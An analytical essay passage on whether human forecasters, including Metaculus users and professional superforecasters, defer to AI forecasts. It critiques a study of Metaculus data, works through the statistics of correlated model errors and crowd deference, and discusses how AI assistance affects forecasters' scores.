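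Later in 2023, copying a model would still have been a mistake. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, entered a Metaculus tournament with 843 participants from July to October. Its forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question, and they were significantly worse than the human crowd's median. Forecasters who ignored language models in that period might well treat a good one differently.

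Even a clearly positive coefficient would have been hard to interpret, because one could arise without the community following the models. All three differences in the regression subtract the same November forecast. Suppose a false rumour raises the community's forecast from 30% to 40% in late October, and the forecast is back at 30% by February. The models' forecast, which the rumour didn't affect, is also 30%. The shift and the models' pull are then both −10 points, so the community appears to have followed the models. Controlling for the outcome removes little of this effect, because the outcome's pull depends mostly on whether the event happened.

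The models' training data also included information that the community learned that winter. According to Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o's training data officially ends in October 2023. News in December 2022 that made an event look likelier could have raised both the community's February forecast and the one GPT-4o gave in 2025, even if the event never happened. And if the training data included Metaculus pages, the community's forecasts may have influenced the models' forecasts.

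### What a median hides

The community prediction is a median, which makes it "fairly insensitive to outliers", in Metaculus's words. It is therefore poorly suited to detecting a few people who copy an AI.

Suppose nine people forecast 20%, 25%, 28%, 29%, 30%, 31%, 32%, 40% and 50%, and an AI says 70%. If the two highest forecasters copy the AI, the median stays at 30%, but the average rises from 32% to 37%. If the two lowest copy it instead, the median rises only to 32%, while the average rises to 42%. In both cases two of the nine people have stopped forecasting independently, but the median has moved by at most two percentage points.

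Spiro also checked whether the community predictions varied less after the launch and found no difference (p = 0.94). But this test compares variation between questions. If users were copying the same AI, their forecasts on each question would be closer together, as the volunteers' forecasts were in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, while the medians of different questions could stay as spread out as before. Individual users' forecasts would reveal changes in both kinds of variation. They would also show who had updated between November and February, since people often leave an old forecast standing for months. Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default, so they are unlikely to have distorted the results.

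### Bias by topic

In the third test, Spiro looked for a pattern in the errors. If language models overestimate the chance of some kinds of event more than others, and human forecasters began to make the same errors after ChatGPT, this would suggest that the models influenced them. Spiro sorted the questions by topic and averaged the errors (forecast minus outcome) within each topic. The table gives these averages in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets. A positive number means that the forecasts were too high on average.

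| Topic | Models | Community, questions resolved before November 2022 | Community, questions resolved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16) | −8.1 (8) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

Across the five topics, the models' bias correlates at 0.87 with the community's bias before ChatGPT and at −0.28 with its bias afterwards. If the models had influenced the community, its bias should have become more like theirs. Spiro takes the 0.87 correlation as a sign that the models learned human biases from their training data, and suggests that Metaculus users, many of whom know a lot about technology, may later have noticed AI overconfidence and corrected for it.

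Each correlation uses five data points, and the reversal depends almost entirely on the technology questions. Without them, the correlations are 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after. The later technology figure comes from eight questions. If one fewer of the eight events had happened, the community's bias would have been +4.4 points instead of −8.1. Spiro reports p = 0.92 for the change and calls the analysis suggestive.

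The high correlation before ChatGPT could have arisen without the models learning human biases. If fewer technological breakthroughs happened in those years than the evidence suggested, sensible people and models would both appear too optimistic about technology. The table gives only one figure per topic for the models, apparently covering both periods. Most of the questions come from the earlier period, so the models' figures share more outcomes with the community's earlier figures than with its later ones, which alone would make the earlier resemblance look stronger.

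### Were these forecasters too skilled to defer?

Spiro says one reason no influence appeared is that Metaculus users are "the population least likely to defer uncritically to AI outputs". This is a reasonable guess, and the selective behaviour of the better volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition gives it some support. But Spiro did not test it. The study doesn't compare Metaculus users with a less skilled group, or accurate users with inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether deference is related to skill.

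The evidence that these users are elite is the community's Brier score, which measures the accuracy of their combined forecast, not the typical user's. Spiro recommends repeating the test on Manifold, on Polymarket or with survey panels. Comparing veterans with newcomers within Metaculus would be cleaner, because both groups answer the same questions in the same weeks. It could also cover the years since 2023, when there have been AI forecasts worth copying.

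### Errors that different models share

Spiro's first study also found that the three models' errors were correlated, at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise", and people who consult different chatbots could still make the same mistakes.

Averaging improves forecasts because unrelated errors partly cancel. If N forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has errors that correlate at ρ, their average is as good as the average of

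N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

forecasters with unrelated errors. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same factor for combining experts and notes that many copies of one expert are worth no more than one. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 3 / 2.54 = 1.18. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the limit for an endless supply of such models.

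| Correlation of errors | Effective number, 3 models | Effective number, 15 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

However, the 0.77 is much less informative than it looks. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of a question is the same for every model. The errors are therefore all negative when the event happens and all positive when it doesn't, so even unrelated forecasts will have correlated errors.

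Suppose two people know nothing and pick numbers at random between 0% and 100% for events that are really coin tosses. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, which both sets of errors share, and each person's picks add a variance of 0.083 of their own. Their errors correlate at

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

That is nearly Spiro's figure, even though the two people's forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who always state the true probability have errors that correlate at exactly 1, although neither has made a mistake. The correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show how far the models share mistaken beliefs. It does imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would improve their score only a little, since averaging doesn't remove the luck in the outcomes.

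Spiro compares this correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in crowds, citing Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014). The comparison is fair only if those figures also come from yes/no questions, with the outcome subtracted from each forecast. A better comparison would have been the same correlation among individual Metaculus users, which would probably also be high.

Other studies avoid this problem and still find that models have a lot in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a set with three wrong options per question, pairs of the 71 models chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Some agreement above 33% is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models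 agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities, a task in which luck in the outcome plays no part. Their errors correlated at 0.83, but at only about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. High correlations also occur outside language models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), errors within groups of similar disease-forecasting models often correlated above 0.95.

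For current models with access to news, the best evidence comes from *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting startup Mantic. It compares five models' probabilities, rather than their errors, on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

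Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best team of five forecasts, on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. These numbers are rough because the teams were chosen and scored on the same questions, but they suggest that someone who asks a second chatbot may learn very little.

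### When a crowd consults the same AI

Forecasters who defer to the same AI share its errors, so the best weight for one person to give it can be far too high for a crowd. Suppose 100 people forecast an event, and each typically misses the best possible forecast by 20 points, in unrelated directions. Their average typically misses by 20 / √100 = 2 points. An AI typically misses by 10. Somebody who cares only about her own accuracy should give the AI a weight of 0.8, which reduces her typical miss from 20 points to 9. If all 100 do this, their own errors still cancel, but every forecast now includes the same error from the AI, so the average typically misses by 8 points instead of 2.

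Real people read the same newspapers, so their errors are never unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.2, the result changes.

| Weight everyone gives the AI | Crowd's typical miss, unrelated human errors | Crowd's typical miss, human errors correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 0.8 (best for each person) | 8.0 points | 8.2 points |
| Best for the crowd | 2.0 points (weight 0.04) | 6.7 points (weight 0.45) |

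When human errors are correlated, the crowd gains slightly if everyone defers heavily, but it would gain more if everyone deferred about half as much. So Ana could be right to give an AI forecast most of the weight when forecasting for herself, but wrong to do so when a website will average her forecast with a hundred others. Using different AIs would help much only if their errors were different. In the first column, if the 100 people split evenly between three equally good models whose errors correlate at 0.65, the crowd's average forecast misses by 7 points instead of 8. If the models' errors were unrelated, it would miss by 4.6.

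Atwell and Twyman (2023), in *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, make the general point that people who attend to the same information in the same way can become more accurate individually without making the group more accurate. Metaculus guards against one form of this by hiding the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. But it can't hide forecasts that users get from a chatbot.

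*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a correction for crowds in which everyone sees the same AI forecast. The method compares the averages of people's first and revised estimates, then moves the final answer towards the first average if people gave the AI too much weight, or away from it if they gave the AI too little. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected answer was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the unassisted crowd and the assisted crowd. To use the method, a forecasting site would have to ask its users for an estimate before they consult an AI. Those first estimates would also supply the record that Spiro's study lacked.

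## How leading forecasters use AI forecasts in their own work

A forecast on Metaculus doesn't show whether the forecaster consulted an AI first, but several leading forecasters and their employers have described how they use AI. Most of them sell forecasts, and hardly any give the numbers needed to measure how much they defer to AI.

"Using AI" can also mean several things. Ana might ask a chatbot to summarise the Bank of England's latest minutes, which isn't deference because she hasn't seen a forecast. She might settle on 30% and then look at the AI's 70% to see whether she has missed something. That is deference only if she then changes her number. Or she might average the two and submit 50%, which is deference by design. The distinction isn't always clear in practice, since a summary that stresses the reasons for a cut may bring her close to 70% before she sees that figure.

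### Research, second opinions and adoption

Forecasters seem most comfortable describing AI as a research tool. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes in his newsletter Telling the Future that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. He says a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week.

Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to writing reports, but says it always has "humans in the loop" for client work. It doesn't say what those humans do, and the phrase would cover both a superforecaster who approves an AI forecast and one who never looks at it. The company benefits if clients think people are necessary, but it also has a growing stake in AI. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Hatch, says the company is building its own AI forecasting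 tools.

Yann Riviere, the forecaster at Mantic, comes closer to describing deference. He told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. Presumably he sometimes changes a forecast after seeing the AI's, but he doesn't say by how much. His description would fit moving the usual third of the way towards a colleague's estimate, or moving half of the way. Mantic sells AI forecasts, so it benefits when a professional forecaster says he treats its AI as a peer.

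FutureSearch, another company that sells AI forecasts, seems to have gone furthest towards adopting the AI's number. In an edited interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, said that the company first predicted the future of AI with people, then with teams of people and AI, and now with "much more just AI". The company changed who makes its forecasts, which is different from a skilled forecaster revising their own forecast towards an AI's.

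FutureSearch also employs a superforecaster, Tom Liptay. Schwarz told Hürriyet Daily News that Liptay "knows that these things are going to surpass him". This is his employer's account, and even if it is accurate, someone who expects AI to overtake him in a few years might give it very little weight today. Schwarz also said that superforecasters tend to think their own forecasts are close to the best possible. Those who believe this might treat a good AI as an equal but would see little reason to defer to it further.

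### Almost a before-and-after record

A skilled forecaster's probabilities before and after seeing an AI forecast would be much more informative than any of these accounts. The closest published case seems to be in Astral Codex Ten, where Scott Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system, which the company had offered him for the article, gave 7%, and Preseen's gave 8.8%. He also asked a human superforecaster, who said 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

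Alexander doesn't say whether she had seen the AI forecasts. If she had, she may have moved towards them from 2% or from 20%, but if she hadn't, the agreement can't be due to deference.

He also describes rejecting an AI forecast himself. The two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause to which he says his movement has committed much of its money and energy. He decided that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have a proven record, and noted that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI's progress. But he admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his worldview.

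One of the best forecasters Schwarz has worked with apparently makes a similar distinction. He expects to lose to FutureSearch's system on near-term questions but to have a large advantage in a world that AI has transformed. Forecasters who ignore an AI on unfamiliar questions may be using it selectively in a way that improves their accuracy, or they may be making an excuse to keep an opinion they like. It is hard to tell which until many such questions have resolved.

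### Surveys and rules

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how common each kind of use is among superforecasters or Pros. The Forecasting Research Institute's February survey asked superforecasters when AI would beat their benchmark, but not whether they consult AI.

Metaculus, by contrast, knows a good deal about how people build bots, because it surveys bot makers after each tournament and requires prize winners to answer. It received 58 responses in spring 2026. It could send the Pros a similar questionnaire. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* says that human forecasters, including Pros, also use language models, so "the human ceiling is itself moving". But its only figure for the benefit comes from Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, whose participants were ordinary Prolific users.

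The competition rules don't reveal much either. Metaculus (2025) lets people use AI tools as long as their submissions "reflect their own decisions and understanding". A forecaster who copies an AI's forecast because she has decided it is better than her own could argue that she has complied. The rules don't require her to disclose the copying, and they don't cover whether the site may show AI forecasts to its users.

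Bots face a stricter "no human in the loop" rule. In 2024, Metaculus explained that a bot's owner must not let a personal forecast influence the bot's forecast on that question. Owners also may not preview the bot's answers to open questions and then adjust the bot. The 2026 Metaculus tournaments kept the ban. It makes the contests a cleaner test of AI alone, but they therefore can't show what happens when a skilled person corrects an AI forecast.

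### Whether human corrections help

Good Judgment maintains that skilled people still add judgement, especially where data are sparse. Hatch's examples include geopolitics, policy and the behaviour of institutions. Good Judgment also cites March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices increasingly implied that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices would have changed its forecast along with the market.

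That is a plausible guess about the *Financial Times*'s system, which relied heavily on such prices, but Good Judgment has no AI forecast from that week for comparison. The guess is less convincing for Cassi's system, which has done better than market prices on ForecastBench. Good Judgment also says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small and gives no scores. Hatch himself says that nobody has run a head-to-head test on the hard cases and that "anyone declaring a winner today is guessing".

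Some of the better evidence for human judgement comes from people who work with AI companies. Schwarz said that FutureSearch's research this year found language models missing politicians' deeper motives. For example, a human forecaster might realise that a president needed a bill to pass to save face before a conference, while the model missed this. But the research compared an ordinary model with FutureSearch's own system, which apparently made fewer such mistakes. Better software may therefore fix some of the errors that people now catch, though FutureSearch has an interest in that conclusion. De Neufville says that AI systems sometimes misapply probability, are too confident in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make, but that human forecasters have the same problems.

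The opposing view is that as AI forecasts improve, people will find fewer real errors and will more often change forecasts that were already good. The Hindustan Times expects the advantage to shift from people to AI, though it thinks people will stay better at collecting real-world information. Schwarz expects more AI forecasts that prove accurate even though their reasoning makes little sense to people. Human reviewers would be most tempted to change these forecasts.

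Most of the evidence for this view is that AI forecasts are becoming more accurate, which doesn't test the effect of human corrections. Individual examples show how a correction could make a forecast worse. In early 2025, the Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl, and the bots gave 20%. He didn't attend. Metaculus thinks the Pros put too much weight on his attendance in the previous two years and his association with Donald Trump. Replacing the bots' forecast with the Pros' would have worsened the Brier score from 0.04 to 0.61. But this question was hand-picked, and the Pros were clearly more accurate overall that quarter, so replacing the bots' forecasts on every question would have improved accuracy overall.

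Berger and colleagues' analysis is closer to a real test because it looked at what happened when people could overrule the machine. Letting them do so made its answers worse on average, but they were paid online workers, and superforecasters might do better.

Both sides could be right about the same reviewer. Suppose the AI's forecast is too low by e, and she raises it by d. The part of the expected Brier score that depends on the forecast changes from e² to (e − d)², so her correction helps only if

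d < 2e.

If the AI says 20% and she changes it to 40%, she improves the forecast only if the true chance is above 30%.

Now suppose she changes each of ten forecasts by 20 points. Three of them were 30 points off because the AI had misread something, and she moves those in the right direction. Each of these changes improves the expected score by 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, for a total of 0.24. The other seven forecasts were exactly right, and each change worsens the expected score by 0.04, for a total of 0.28. She has improved every forecast that was seriously wrong but made the ten slightly worse on average. If the AI had been 30 points off on four of the ten, her changes would have helped overall. A reviewer who was useful last year may therefore do harm this year if the AI has improved and she changes its forecasts as often as before.

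Companies whose staff review AI forecasts could test this by saving each forecast before and after the review and scoring both. They would also need to weigh any gain in accuracy against the cost of the review. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, experts probably won't review most AI forecasts, even if their review would improve them.

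Keeping people involved also has benefits that have little to do with accuracy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in the process, because a good planning exercise makes experts and decision makers think about the future together. He also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarisation. A person who works out her own forecast first gets much of the benefit that someone who simply copies an AI misses, even if she then gives the AI nearly all the weight.

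### Scores earned with AI help

When skilled people use AI, their scores stop measuring what they can do without it. Suppose a forecaster's unaided Brier score is 0.12, an AI's is 0.10, and the mean product of their errors is 0.08. The best weight on the AI is

(0.12 − 0.08) / (0.12 + 0.10 − 0.16) = 0.67.

If she gives the AI's forecast that weight on every question, she scores 0.093. Anyone who sees only the published scores will conclude that she is a better forecaster than the AI, although she would score worse than the AI without its forecasts.

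The mistake gets bigger if somebody uses her published forecasts to calculate how much she should defer. Two thirds of each forecast is now the AI's, so the mean product of her errors and the AI's has risen to

⅓ × 0.08 + ⅔ × 0.10 = 0.093,

the same as her new Brier score. The formula then gives the AI a weight of zero. That is correct advice for a forecast that already contains the AI's number, since moving it further would make it worse. But it would be bad advice for her first estimate, which should still move two thirds of the way.

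The same problem affects the contests between Pros and bots. Wilson reports that the AI team's average score against the Pros rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −0.26 in summer 2026. If the Pros relied more on AI over that period, AI systems gained more on unaided people than these scores suggest. The near-tie in summer would then be between AI systems and people with AI help, and might mean that the people added little to the AI forecasts they used. Or the Pros may have added a lot to forecasts from ordinary chatbots, which are less accurate than the best specialised systems. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

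This problem probably affects the superforecasters' scores from July 2024 less, because AI models were then clearly less accurate than superforecasters. A contest could measure current forecasters' unaided skill by scoring estimates they make before consulting an AI.
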